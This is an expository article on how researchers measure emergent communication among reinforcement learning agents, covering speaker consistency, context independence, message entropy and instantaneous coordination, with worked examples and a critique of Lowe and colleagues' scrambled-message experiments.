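# Positive signaling and positive listening: measuring communication among reinforcement learning agents, and whether the measures separate reports from directives

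## Learning agents, messages and the two questions about them

Researchers look for positive signaling and positive listening when artificial agents learn to communicate. An agent shows positive signaling when its messages depend on what it observes or does, and positive listening when the messages it receives change its behavior. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, sorted the existing measures of communication into these two classes. Their agents learned by trial and error and could send each other symbols with no agreed meanings. A further question is whether a message reports how things are or directs the listener to do something.

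### Agents that learn from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses the running example of robots that gather apples on a grid. Each robot and apple has a skill level, and robots standing next to an apple can collect it only if their levels add up to at least the apple's. An agent's observation is the data it receives at each step, here the positions of robots and apples. Its actions are moving in one of four directions, trying to collect an apple, and doing nothing. The reward is a number that follows the action, for instance 1 when any robot collects an apple and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each action a probability based on what the agent has observed.

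The agent starts out acting at random and is never told which action was right. Reinforcement learning adjusts its policy so that it becomes more likely to take actions that led to more reward over time.

When several agents share a world, each usually sees only part of it. In one version of the apple game, a robot observes only the squares around it, so it may have no reason to move toward an apple just out of view. The agents also learn at the same time. Each robot's environment includes the other robots, so it keeps changing as their policies change. The textbook's term for this is non-stationarity, and it is a major reason that learning is guaranteed to converge only in restricted kinds of game.

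A message channel may help with both difficulties, since an agent can share what another cannot see or announce its own next action. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) compared 29 publications on such channels and found no design that was best for every problem.

### Symbols without preset meanings

Albrecht and colleagues model a channel by splitting each action into a part that acts on the world (move, collect) and a message. The message doesn't change the world and only appears in the other agents' observations, possibly garbled or lost if the designer wants a noisy channel. In most of this research, sending a message also carries no penalty, which game theorists call cheap talk.

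The set-up gives symbols no built-in meaning. For an untrained speaker, sending symbol 3 is just one more available action, and the listener has to learn what to do when symbol 3 arrives. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe emergent communication as the study of how language-like systems arise from scratch under these conditions. In their typical example, one neural network receives an object and emits a string of symbols. A second network receives the string along with several candidate objects and picks one. Both earn reward if the pick is right. The first strings are meaningless, and they acquire a use only because training strengthens whatever habits of sending and choosing happened to earn reward.

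### The two-state game

The smallest version goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who introduced signaling games in 1969. As Freeborn (2025) describes it in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, the world is in state 0 or state 1, with equal probability. The speaker sees the state and sends message A or B. The listener sees only the message and performs act 0 or act 1. Both earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise.

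In one successful arrangement, the speaker sends A in state 0 and B in state 1, and the listener answers A with act 0 and B with act 1. The arrangement works just as well if both agents swap A and B. Lewis called both versions signaling systems. Chance determines which one a pair of learners ends up with.

Freeborn describes the learning with urns. The speaker has an urn for each state, holding balls marked A and B. The listener has an urn for each message, holding balls marked act 0 and act 1. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn and, after a success, adds another of the same kind.

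A short calculation shows how slowly learning begins. The chance of success in the first round is 1/2. Suppose the state was 0, the speaker sent A, the listener chose act 0, and both were rewarded. The speaker's chance of sending A in state 0 is now 2/3, and so is the listener's chance of answering A with act 0. The chance of success rises to 11/18 (about 0.61) in state 0 but falls to 5/12 (about 0.42) in state 1, because the speaker still sends A there half the time and the listener now favors act 0 after A, which is wrong in state 1. The average rises only from 0.50 to 0.51. The loss in state 1 goes away only as the speaker comes to use B there.

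If neither player acts at random, the speaker and the listener each have four possible rules, so we can list everything that could go wrong by going through sixteen pairings.

| Speaker | Listener | Pairings | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different message in each state | A different act for each message, in step with the speaker | 2 | 1 |
| A different message in each state | A different act for each message, out of step with the speaker | 2 | 0 |
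| A different message in each state | The same act always | 4 | 1/2 |
| The same message always | A different act for each message | 4 | 1/2 |
| The same message always | The same act always | 4 | 1/2 |

Twelve of the sixteen pairings earn one half, which is what the players would earn with no channel. In four of those twelve, the message fully reveals the state, but the listener ignores it. In another four, the listener would respond to a different message, but the speaker always sends the same one. Two pairings earn nothing, even though in both the speaker is perfectly informative and the listener is perfectly responsive.

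### Why a rise in reward was too coarse an answer

Up to 2019, the usual evidence for communication was that agents with a channel earned more reward than agents without one. Lowe and colleagues accepted this as a sign that the agents made some use of the channel, and thought it an adequate measure in games where agents only send and interpret signals. But they called reward "only a coarse measure" in worlds where agents also move about and affect one another. If one training method scores higher than another there, its agents may communicate better, or they may only be better at another part of the task, such as gathering apples.

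A score that stays flat when agents are given a channel is also hard to interpret. Agents without a channel can sometimes coordinate by settling into a convention, like always keeping to the left, so agents that communicate may earn no more than they do. Cutting the channel after training and watching the score fall is not much help either, because neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input. A network that has always received messages may do worse when they are all set to zero, even if they never held anything useful. Lowe and colleagues therefore advised training separate agents from scratch, with and without the channel.

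A communication channel can affect a model's performance in opposing ways that leave its overall accuracy almost unchanged. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) studied pairs of language models in which the sender passes its internal numerical representations to the receiver instead of text. On a set of school mathematics problems, adding the channel lowered the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by only one percentage point. Zhang and Emu then replaced each message with one that the sender had produced for a different problem, and accuracy fell to 6.17 points below the level with no message. Accuracy was 5.17 points higher with the message for the right problem than with the replacement, so the benefit of the right message nearly cancelled the harm from adding the channel. The sample contained 100 problems, and both estimates changed sign with a larger model,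 so the particular numbers matter less than the cancellation.

Agents can earn the best possible reward without interpreting signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) had agents take turns as speaker and listener in a signaling game where the speaker never sees what the listener does. Every population reached the best possible reward, but in some of them the listener performed an act that the speaker would not have chosen on receiving the same signal. This can happen because each agent keeps separate records for speaking and listening, so two agents, P and Q, can use a different code in each direction. For example, P sends a signal for state 0 and Q answers with act 0, while Q sends the same signal for state 1 and P answers with act 1. Both exchanges earn the full reward. A newcomer cannot coordinate with both agents, because it would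 have to answer the same signal differently depending on who sent it, and the populations with mismatched codes did fail to coordinate with new partners. Shared interpretations emerged when at least three agents all interacted with one another from the start.

### Two questions, and a way to measure dependence

Lowe and colleagues replace the single question about reward with two narrower ones. The first is whether the message depends on what the speaker observes or does. The second is whether the message changes what the listener does. The sixteen pairings show that either answer can be yes while the other is no.

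An example from *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the second question. Three predators hunt prey on a ten-by-ten grid. At step 9 one of them finds the prey and broadcasts. At step 10 another predator, blind by design, reverses direction and heads for the prey. This is probably listening, but a single run cannot rule out that the blind predator was about to turn anyway. For an overall measure, the paper uses the reward gained when communication is switched on.

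Most of the finer measures rest on mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For variables X and Y the formula is

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log( p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ),

where the sum runs over every combination of values. The fraction compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so if they were independent. Under independence every fraction is 1, every logarithm is 0, and so is the total.

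Take a speaker in the two-state game that usually sends A in state 0 and B in state 1 but slips one time in five. The joint probabilities are:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| State 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| State 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each state and each message has probability 0.5, so if they were independent, every cell would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The two common cells each contribute 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.271, and the two rare cells each contribute 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about −0.132. The total is about 0.28 bits, or about 0.19 nats with natural logarithms, since one bit is about 0.69 nats. Both units appear in this literature, and a reader who mixes them up will misjudge a result by nearly a third. Freeborn uses bits. Lowe and colleagues use nats in their tables, which give the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of a random choice among four messages as 1.386, the natural logarithm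 of 4.

A speaker that is always right would score 1 bit, which is all the uncertainty about two equally likely states. A speaker that is right 80 percent of the time scores less than a third of that. The measure does not depend on which message goes with which state, so swapping the 0.4s and the 0.1s gives the same result. It is also symmetric, in that the message carries as much information about the state as the state does about the message, so the score alone cannot be used to tell what caused what.

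*When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) applies the measure to language models that play strategic games and exchange strings of digits. It computes the mutual information between the receiver's action and the most frequent symbol in the message received, then compares this with the value computed after shuffling whole message streams between runs. Receivers' decisions varied with the messages that other models had produced, but unstructured noise in the same format did not affect them.

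Conditional mutual information measures how much information two variables share once a third is known. Over a whole year, umbrellas and traffic jams are correlated because rain makes both more common. Among rainy days alone, or dry days alone, the correlation may disappear. To calculate conditional mutual information, one computes the mutual information separately for each value of the third variable and averages the results, weighting each by how often that value occurs. Conditioning can also reveal a link that does not show up in the pooled data.

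### Report or directive

Suppose someone calls from the kitchen, either "The pan is on fire" or "Turn off the stove." Both calls depend on what the caller sees, and either may send the hearer to the stove. The first is a report, meant to say how things are, and the second is a directive, meant to get someone to act.

English grammar distinguishes reports from directives, but a learned symbol has no grammar to mark the difference. In the two-state game, message A goes with state 0 and leads to act 0, so "the state is 0" seems as good a translation as "perform act 0", unless one of the criteria philosophers have proposed can decide between them. Lowe and colleagues noted that an agent might send a message to get another agent to act, to share an observation or to reveal what it had done earlier, and they called for new metrics to evaluate these possibilities.

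## Positive signaling: does the message depend on what the speaker sees or does?

Lowe and colleagues define positive signaling over a whole episode, in which an agent sends a sequence of messages m̄, receives a sequence of observations ō and takes a sequence of actions ā. The agent exhibits positive signaling if m̄ has any statistical dependence on ō or ā. They admit that this definition is very loose and that most agents with a communication channel will meet it to some degree, so researchers usually measure how much an agent signals.

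### Two kinds of dependence joined by "or"

A message can depend on what the speaker sees without depending on what it does. Suppose a robot stands in a watchtower and sends A when apples appear in the east and B when they appear in the west, and each happens half the time. Its messages carry 1 bit of information about its observations but none about its actions, because it always stands still.

The reverse can happen too. Suppose a robot has the same view every time, sends A or B at random, and then goes left after A and right after B. Its messages carry 1 bit of information about its actions and none about what it sees. Both robots exhibit positive signaling, but the watchtower robot could be reporting what it sees, while this one is announcing its next move.

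In most tasks, agents choose their actions based on what they observe, so a message that varies with what the speaker observes will usually also vary with what it does. A researcher who measures one dependence may therefore be detecting the other.

The definition also ignores the order of events. Imagine a speaker that sends random symbols to a listener that turns left on A and right on B. If the speaker can see the listener turn, its later observations depend on its messages, so it meets the definition even though nothing it had seen or done influenced what it sent. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by using the mutual information between a message and everything the speaker has observed, done, sent and received so far (its trajectory), which also covers things it saw long ago. They used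 this quantity partly to reward speakers for being informative during training.

### Speaker consistency

The measure that Lowe and colleagues rely on most concerns only the speaker's actions. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced speaker consistency (SC) to detect, for example, an agent that always sends the same symbol when it is cleaning a river. Lowe and colleagues compute it as the mutual information between a message and the speaker's own next action:

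SC = I(a; m).

The joint probability p(a, m) in SC is the share of episodes in which the speaker sent m and then did a. The earlier speaker that slips one time in five has an SC of 0.28 bits, or 0.19 nats, if the two rows of its table stand for "go left" and "go right" instead of the two states.

SC cannot exceed the uncertainty about the action, which is 1 bit for two equally likely actions. If an agent always takes the same action, its SC is zero whatever it sends, so the watchtower robot scores zero. An agent also scores zero if it describes something it saw several steps ago that has no bearing on its next move. Lowe and colleagues therefore treat a positive SC as sufficient but not necessary for positive signaling.

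Synonyms do not lower SC in this form. Suppose an agent sends A or B before going left and C or D before going right, choosing at random within each pair. An observer can still tell from the message which way the agent will go, and SC is still 1 bit.

The original formula of Jaques and colleagues gives a different answer, because they wanted to know how close the speaker comes to a one-to-one match between messages and actions. Their score is

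½ · [ average over m of (1 − H(a|m)/H_max) + average over a of (1 − H(m|a)/H_max) ],

where H(a|m) is the entropy of the actions that go with message m, H(m|a) is the entropy of the messages that go with action a, and H_max is the largest value each entropy could take. (The formula as printed has sums in place of the averages, but only averages keep the score between 0 and 1, the range that Jaques and colleagues state.) In the synonym example, every message settles the action, so the first average is 1. Each action leaves two of the four messages open, which is 1 bit out of a possible 2, so the second average is 0.5. The score is 0.75.

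The two versions can disagree completely. For an agent that always goes left and always sends A, the mutual information is 0, but the normalized score is 1 if the averages include only the message and action that occur. Two papers that report "speaker consistency" may therefore be using quite different measures.

### Context independence

Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018), in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*, trained a speaker to tell a listener which blocks to collect on a small grid. They wanted to know whether each concept in a task, such as a color or a number, had a symbol of its own that kept its meaning from one task to the next. Their measure, context independence (CI), starts by finding for each concept c the symbol that most reliably indicates it. This is the symbol m with the highest p(c|m), written mᶜ. Then

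CI = (1/|C|) · Σ p(mᶜ|c) · p(c|mᶜ),

where the sum runs over all concepts and |C| is the number of concepts. The first factor is how often the speaker uses the symbol when the concept is present. The second is how often the concept is present when the speaker uses the symbol. An utterance may contain several symbols for several concepts, so Bogin and colleagues estimate both factors with IBM Model 1, an algorithm from machine translation that works out which words in one language correspond to which words in another.

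One of their trained speakers usually sent 7 for yellow, 2 for red and 8 for blue, followed by 6 for one, 0 for two and 3 for three, so its usual message for "two yellow" was 7, 0. But it tended to send just 8 for "two blue", and it had a separate symbol, 9, for "three blue". This language scored 0.74, where a perfectly regular one would score 1.

Synonyms can lower CI. Suppose red and blue are equally common concepts and each message is one symbol. If the speaker has two symbols for each color and chooses between them with equal probability, p(mᶜ|c) is 1/2 for both colors and CI falls to 0.5, although a listener could still identify the color every time. *Emergent Language*, a survey from 2024, also describes CI as restrictive for languages in which synonyms are common.

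A speaker that always sends A also scores 0.5 in this example. It sends A every time it sees red, so p(A|red) is 1, and red is present half the time when it sends A, so p(red|A) is 1/2. The same goes for blue. CI therefore gives the same score to a speaker that always reveals the color and a speaker that never reveals anything. With one concept and one symbol per message, a speaker whose symbols are independent of the concepts can score anything up to 1/|C|. Lowe and colleagues list CI as sufficient evidence of positive signaling, but only a score above 1/|C| proves that the symbols depend on the concepts.

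Rare symbols can also distort the score. Suppose the speaker sends A for red nine times in ten and B otherwise, and sends C for blue nine times in ten and A otherwise. The formula selects B for red because B is never used for blue, so red contributes only 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the sum. With A, the usual symbol for red, it would have contributed 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A message can be informative even if its CI score is low. Bogin and colleagues also tested an artificial speaker that had a fixed random string for every task. Each string identified its task unambiguously, but the strings had no reusable parts, and this speaker scored between 0.09 and 0.17. A speaker that sent symbols at random scored between 0.01 and 0.03. CI also depends on vocabulary size and the number of concepts, and Bogin and colleagues warn that scores are comparable only when both are equal. Researchers must also list the concepts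 beforehand, which is easy for colored blocks and much harder for a game whose observations are tables of numbers.

### Message entropy

A simpler practice is to compute the entropy of the speaker's messages,

H(m) = −Σ p(m) · log p(m),

which measures the uncertainty about which message the speaker will send. Researchers often compute it for one input at a time and take a low value to mean that the speaker consistently describes that input in the same way. Lowe and colleagues object that a speaker that always sends the same message, whatever it sees and does, also has low entropy. They conclude that entropy measures neither signaling nor listening.

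Eccles and colleagues write mutual information as a difference between two entropies, and this makes clear what is missing:

I(m; x) = H(m) − H(m|x).

H(m) is the entropy of the messages overall. H(m|x) is the average entropy that remains once the speaker's trajectory x is known. An informative speaker needs a high value of the first and a low value of the second. Here are four speakers in the two-state game, where x is just the state, with all values in bits:

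| Speaker | H(m) | H(m\|x) | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in state 0, B in state 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, but slips one time in five | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A or B at random | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The entropy for a given input is zero for both the perfect speaker and the speaker that always sends A. The overall entropy is the same for the perfect speaker and the random one. Either number alone can mislead, but the difference between them is always zero for a speaker that only sends A.

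### The matrix game with random payoffs

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on agents whose messages they could check for any real effect. They used matrix games, in which two players each choose an action and a table gives the reward for each combination. They added a round of messages before the players chose.

At the start of each round, the program fills a payoff table for each agent with draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3. Both agents see both tables. One agent, picked at random, sends a message, and the other reads it and replies. Then they act at the same time and collect their rewards. They keep no memory of earlier rounds. Their interests are neither identical nor opposed, so they have some reason to coordinate.

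The tables came in three sizes. Agents with two actions each (2x2) had 4 messages to choose from, agents with four actions (4x4) had 6, and agents with eight actions (8x8) had 10. The agents learned by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes a choice more likely if it earned more than expected and less likely if it earned less. Lowe and colleagues trained each pair for 250,000 episodes and repeated this from ten random starting points.

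They redrew the payoffs to make each agent uncertain about what the other would do, in the hope that a message would then be worth sending. All three measures suggested that this had worked. The table compares the learned messages with random ones, with SC and entropy in nats:

| Measure | 2x2: learned / random | 4x4: learned / random | 8x8: learned / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 0.187 / 0.001 | 0.476 / 0.008 | 0.541 / 0.016 |
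| Message entropy | 1.116 / 1.386 | 0.934 / 1.789 | 0.855 / 2.298 |
| CI | 0.408 / 0.137 | 0.369 / 0.057 | 0.182 / 0.021 |

SC and CI were higher than for random messages and entropy was lower, as one would expect of agents that communicate. Lowe and colleagues plotted the policies of one 2x2 pair and saw that one agent was clearly signaling its next action. An obvious possible explanation was that signaling might benefit both agents, since each does better if it can predict the other.

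Lowe and colleagues then trained agents whose messages never arrived. Each agent sent its message as before, but the other received a symbol drawn at random, unrelated to the one sent. No message could affect the other agent's behavior or anyone's reward. They still computed SC from the messages that the agents had sent. In another condition they switched off the training of the messages, and in a third they gave each agent two separate networks, one for acting and one for sending messages. These are the SC values in nats, with standard errors:

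| Condition | 2x2 | 4x4 | 8x8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.202 ± 0.040 | 0.510 ± 0.094 | 0.541 ± 0.090 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 ± 0.038 | 0.487 ± 0.051 | 0.597 ± 0.091 |
| Untrained messages | 0.171 ± 0.033 | 0.428 ± 0.025 | 0.686 ± 0.049 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 ± 0.002 | 0.124 ± 0.011 | 0.020 ± 0.019 |

(The default 2x2 value differs a little from the 0.187 above because Lowe and colleagues computed this set over the last 10,000 games of training and the earlier one on separate test games.)

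Scrambling made no detectable difference to SC. In the 2x2 games, agents whose messages nobody could receive scored 0.198 nats, about as much as the speaker that makes a mistake one time in five, whose messages would be quite useful to a listener. Rewards did not depend on the messages either. In the 2x2 games, the agents earned 1.43 on average by default, 1.42 with scrambled messages, 1.39 with untrained messages and 1.41 with separate networks, and these differences are well within the margin of error. Changing a message by hand in the default condition also had almost no effect on the other agent's choice of action, as measured by CIC.

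### Why the messages matched the actions

The network's design explains this. In all conditions but the last, each agent had a single network that processed the payoff tables and any message the agent had received. The last shared layer fed two output layers, one that chose the action and one that chose the message. For each option, an output layer computed a weighted sum of the numbers in the shared layer, and it was most likely to choose the option with the highest sum.

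Training makes the shared layer produce clearly different outputs for tables that call for different actions, because the action layer needs that difference to select the right action. The message layer takes the same outputs as input, so it will tend to produce different messages for those tables too, even if its weights are random.

A small example shows how. Suppose the shared layer holds a single number, +2 when the agent is about to go left and −2 when it is about to go right, and the four messages A, B, C and D have the random weights 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Before the agent goes left, the messages score 0.6, −2.2, 1.6 and 0.2, so C scores highest. Before it goes right, the signs flip and B scores highest, with 2.2. If the agent always sends the highest-scoring message, its messages reveal its next action perfectly, even though the message weights were never trained. If it chooses at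 random with probabilities that rise with the scores, as such networks usually do, the link is weaker but still substantial. With the standard formula (probability proportional to e raised to the score) and both directions equally likely, SC is about 0.48 nats.

Lowe and colleagues supported this explanation by plotting the activity of the last hidden layer for 100 2x2 games. The games grouped by the action the agent would take in the shared network, but not in a network used only for messages. The correlation also appeared in the untrained-message condition, which fits the same explanation.

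Lowe and colleagues write that SC "completely disappears" when separate networks produce the messages and actions. That is fair for the 2x2 and 8x8 games but less so for the 4x4 games, where SC was still 0.124 nats, about a quarter of the default and far above the 0.008 of random messages. They do not explain why some SC remained. The message network still receives the payoff tables as input, and messages that vary with the tables may also vary with actions chosen using the same tables.

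### Why nobody used the messages

In the default condition, the messages reached the receiver and carried information about the sender's next action. To test whether they added to what the receiver could already see, Lowe and colleagues trained additional networks, called probes, to predict an agent's action from the other agent's inputs. Removing the message from the probe's input caused no significant loss of accuracy. The receiver could already see both payoff tables, which predicted the sender's action about as well alone as they did with the message.

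SC measures the mutual information between the message and the action pooled over all payoff tables, which is fairly high. Conditional on the table, the mutual information is zero or close to it. Only this conditional mutual information matters for a listener that knows the table.

The messages still satisfied the definition of positive signaling because they depended on the speaker's actions. The untrained message layer could only get that dependence from the speaker's observations. But the experiment disproves the idea that agents produce this pattern because they are sharing information for their mutual benefit. SC cannot distinguish messages sent because they help from messages that are a side effect of how the programmer connected the layers.

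### Fixed payoffs, memory and the reach of the result

When Lowe and colleagues kept the payoffs the same in every round, signaling did not appear. SC was 0.000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to meet but prefer different places. It averaged 0.011 in Matching Pennies, a game of pure conflict. For payoff tables that were drawn at random and then kept fixed, it averaged at most 0.015 at each of the three table sizes. Agents with some common interest settled on one action each, while agents in games of pure conflict cycled through their actions. An SC of zero was almost inevitable when agents settled, because messages cannot carry information about an action that never varies.

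They also ran a version with random payoffs and memory. The agents could see the actions and messages of the previous five rounds, and they learned by A2C, which here took the rewards of several future rounds into account. SC in the 2x2 games was 0.169 nats by default, 0.195 with scrambled messages and 0.016 with separate networks. The larger games showed the same pattern, so the effect does not depend on using REINFORCE or memoryless agents.

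Lowe and colleagues conjecture that the same thing could happen whenever actions and messages share layers, which is common in reinforcement learning, and that it may become "an occasional occurrence" in research on emergent communication. They wanted researchers to check what a measure responds to before drawing conclusions from it.

Jaques and colleagues invented SC for agents that also had the shared design, a common network with separate outputs for actions and messages. Some of these agents received an extra reward for influencing others through their messages, and they had higher SC than those without it. Shared layers alone cannot explain this difference, because both groups had them. They may account for part of each group's score, but Jaques and colleagues did not test this with separate networks.

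### Later work on signaling

There seems to be no direct replication of the scrambled-message experiment. Some later researchers have simply accepted its conclusion. For example, *Emergent Communication with World Models* (2020) assumes that signaling does not imply listening and tests for listening separately.

Others have continued to measure signaling through the speaker's actions. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, had four predators hunt four prey on a seven-by-seven grid. They defined positive signaling as a relation between messages and "observations or actions", but they tested only the relation to actions, by training a classifier to guess an agent's action from the message it had sent. The classifier was most accurate with messages made of continuous numbers and least accurate with single-symbol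 messages.

The design of these agents makes the result hard to interpret. Li and colleagues compute the message and the action from the same encoding of the observation, and they also feed the scores an agent uses to pick its message into the network that picks its action. The message and action would therefore probably correlate even if no other agent paid attention. Still, other evidence suggests that the messages mattered. Agents that could communicate captured far more prey than equally short-sighted agents that could not, and the team did better when a human chose one agent's messages than when that agent's messages were random. Li and colleagues also found that similar observations tended to go with the same message, a kind of signaling that their classifier did not test.

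*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the quantity behind SC as a training target. Its agents send encoded observations, and an additional network pushes them during training toward messages that have high mutual information with the sender's actions. The reasoning is that agents may see everything their partners see and still fail to coordinate their actions. This may be a good way to train a team, but it leaves SC with little value as evidence, because successful training would produce a high score whether or not any agent used the messages.

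*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (2025) equates positive signaling with the correlation between an agent's messages and its observations. Agents in one training condition sent messages that met this standard, but they coordinated less well than agents in a condition where message variables linked their models directly.

In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent has to choose one action that depends on its own state and another that depends on its partner's. The messages carried far more information about the sender's state than about the partner's. The reward for getting both actions right was 0.325 without communication and 0.900 with it. The crucial difference from the matrix game, where both agents could see the payoff tables, is that an agent here can learn its partner's state only from messages.

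Even when messages clearly depend on observations, it can be hard to tell which aspect of the observations they depend on. *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) compares a learned code for steering a vehicle with several candidate meanings. For each candidate it reports the lift, which is how much more often one can guess the candidate correctly from the code than by always guessing its most common value. The lift was 17.6 percentage points for the sector containing the goal and 16.7 points for the required steering bearing. The intervals around these figures overlap heavily, so the code could just as well be about which way to steer as where the goal is.

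The same comparison shows how much the result can depend on the choice of statistic. The lift was only 0.3 points for whether the vehicle was already pointing the right way, and *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* concludes that the code does not track this. Yet the normalized mutual information was 0.218, nearly the same as the 0.232 for the goal sector. The paper warns against comparing these normalized values because each has a different denominator. But a lift of zero does not prove independence either. Suppose a vehicle points the right way 10 percent of the time overall, and 30 percent of the time when a certain symbol appears. "Not pointing the right way" is still the best guess in every case, so the lift is zero. Yet the symbol triples the probability, which is positive signaling by Lowe and colleagues' definition.

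Language models have produced a result similar to the matrix-game one without any training for the task. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, the models read the payoffs in their instructions before exchanging numbers. When GPT-4o had to communicate in decimal numbers and played each of four games once, its most frequent number was 5 in the first game, 3 in the second, 4 in the third and 1 in the fourth. Its choice of number clearly depended on the payoffs, which its partner had also seen.

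The entropy of the numbers was low in each game, which the paper interprets as structure, but low overall entropy also limits what the numbers can convey. In repeated play of the first game, 83.4 percent of the numbers sent were 5s, and a symbol that common carries little information about anything that varies within the game. In all four games, the most common number was also the payoff that each player receives if both cooperate. The models may have been proposing cooperation or merely copying a prominent number from their instructions, and a measure of how the messages depend on the payoffs would give the same result in both cases.

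## Instantaneous coordination: correlation between a message and the listener's action

In the matrix games, the messages correlated with the speaker's actions but had almost no effect on the other agent. A natural next step is to look at the listener's actions instead. Jaques and colleagues did this with instantaneous coordination (IC), the mutual information between a speaker's message and the listener's next action:

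IC = I(mₜ; aₜ₊₁),

where mₜ is the message the speaker sends at step t and aₜ₊₁ is what the listener does one step later.

Instantaneous coordination (IC) uses the formula for SC with the listener's action in place of the speaker's. Lowe and colleagues count how often agent 1 sends each message and agent 2 then takes each action. If the two rows of the earlier table for the speaker that slips one time in five stood for the listener going left and going right, IC would be 0.28 bits.

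Jaques and colleagues had five agents in each game. They averaged the score over all steps and reported the highest result for any pair, to find out whether any two agents were coordinating. They also computed a version with the speaker's action in place of its message, which can detect coordination without a communication channel. Both versions cover only two consecutive steps, so they can miss a message that the listener acts on much later or one that takes several symbols to complete.

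### Listening that IC misses

Lowe and colleagues give an example in which a listener depends heavily on messages but IC is zero. In a 2x2 matrix game with random payoffs, the speaker always truthfully announces what it will do, and the listener then chooses its best response.

Sorting the payoff tables by the listener's best responses shows what happens. With random payoffs, four kinds of table are equally common:

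| Share of rounds | Best response to "I will play 1" | Best response to "I will play 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 2 | 2 |

After either announcement, the listener plays 1 in half of the rounds and 2 in the other half, so an observer who knows only the message learns nothing about what the listener will do. An observer who also knows the payoffs can predict the action much better. If both announcements are equally likely whatever the payoffs, the message provides 1 bit of information about the listener's action in the first two kinds of table and none in the last two. The conditional mutual information is the average, 0.5 bits.

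IC can be misleading even when the responses cancel only partly. Suppose a robot announces which of two apples it will go to. If each apple takes two robots to collect, the listener should go to the same one; otherwise it should go to the other. If the apples take two robots in three rounds out of four, the listener goes to the announced apple 75 percent of the time and IC is 0.19 bits. Once the kind of apple is known, the message predicts the listener's move perfectly and provides 1 bit of information about it.

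### Correlation without listening

Lowe and colleagues accordingly list IC as unnecessary for positive listening in their summary of the measures, but they also list it as sufficient, which a simple case contradicts. Two agents see the same coin toss. The speaker sends A for heads and B for tails. The listener goes left on heads and right on tails, and ignores the messages. A always coincides with left and B with right, so IC is 1 bit, the highest score for two actions. Under the paper's definition, though, an agent listens only if its behavior would differ with the message set to zero, and this agent's behavior would stay the same.

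A speaker that describes the listener's behavior can produce a similar result. Suppose the listener spends half its time cleaning a river and half collecting apples, and at each step it has a 90 percent chance of continuing its current activity. The speaker watches and sends A whenever the listener is cleaning and B whenever it is collecting. The message predicts the listener's next action fairly well, and IC is 0.53 bits, even if the listener never reads the messages.

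A positive IC proves listening if the messages are independent of everything else that affects the listener's action. This condition holds in the two-state game, where the listener sees only the message. It fails when the agents' observations overlap, as in the matrix games, where both agents saw the same payoff tables. Lowe and colleagues warn that listening is difficult to detect by observation alone, and the coin example supports that warning rather than their table.

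One might hope to fix both errors by calculating the mutual information conditional on what the listener can already see. Here are four listeners, with values in bits:

| Listener | IC | Conditional on what it sees | Does it use the message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees random payoffs, responds to announcements | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Sees the coin and acts on the coin | 1 | 0 | No |
| Sees the coin but acts on the message | 1 | 0 | Yes |
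| Sees nothing and acts on the message | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Conditioning gives the right answer for the first two listeners but the wrong one for the third. The second and third listeners behave identically in every round because the message always agrees with the coin, so no statistic computed from these rounds can distinguish them. Distinguishing them would require a round in which the speaker names the wrong side or an experimenter changes the message.

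The mutual information that IC measures is still used as a training target. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) adds a bonus to the team's reward for mutual information between messages that arrive intact and the receiver's actions, and subtracts a penalty for messages damaged on the way. The formula does not condition on what the receiver observes, so a team could get some of the bonus if its speakers named things that everyone can see.

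### Moments of high influence

Jaques and colleagues found almost no IC between agents trained in the ordinary way. They also measured influence at each step as how far the message shifted the listener's action probabilities from their average over the messages the speaker might have sent. The agents that received the extra reward for influence showed high IC, but only when the analysis was limited to steps at which influence was at or above its mean. Influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10 percent of steps. Jaques and colleagues concluded that listeners pay attention to a speaker only when doing so benefits them.

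It is useful to look at these moments separately because pooling all steps can make occasional but perfect listening very hard to detect. Suppose a listener follows the message perfectly in one step out of ten and otherwise chooses between two actions at random. In the steps where it follows the message, IC is 1 bit. Over all steps, its action matches the message 55 percent of the time, and IC is only about 0.007 bits.

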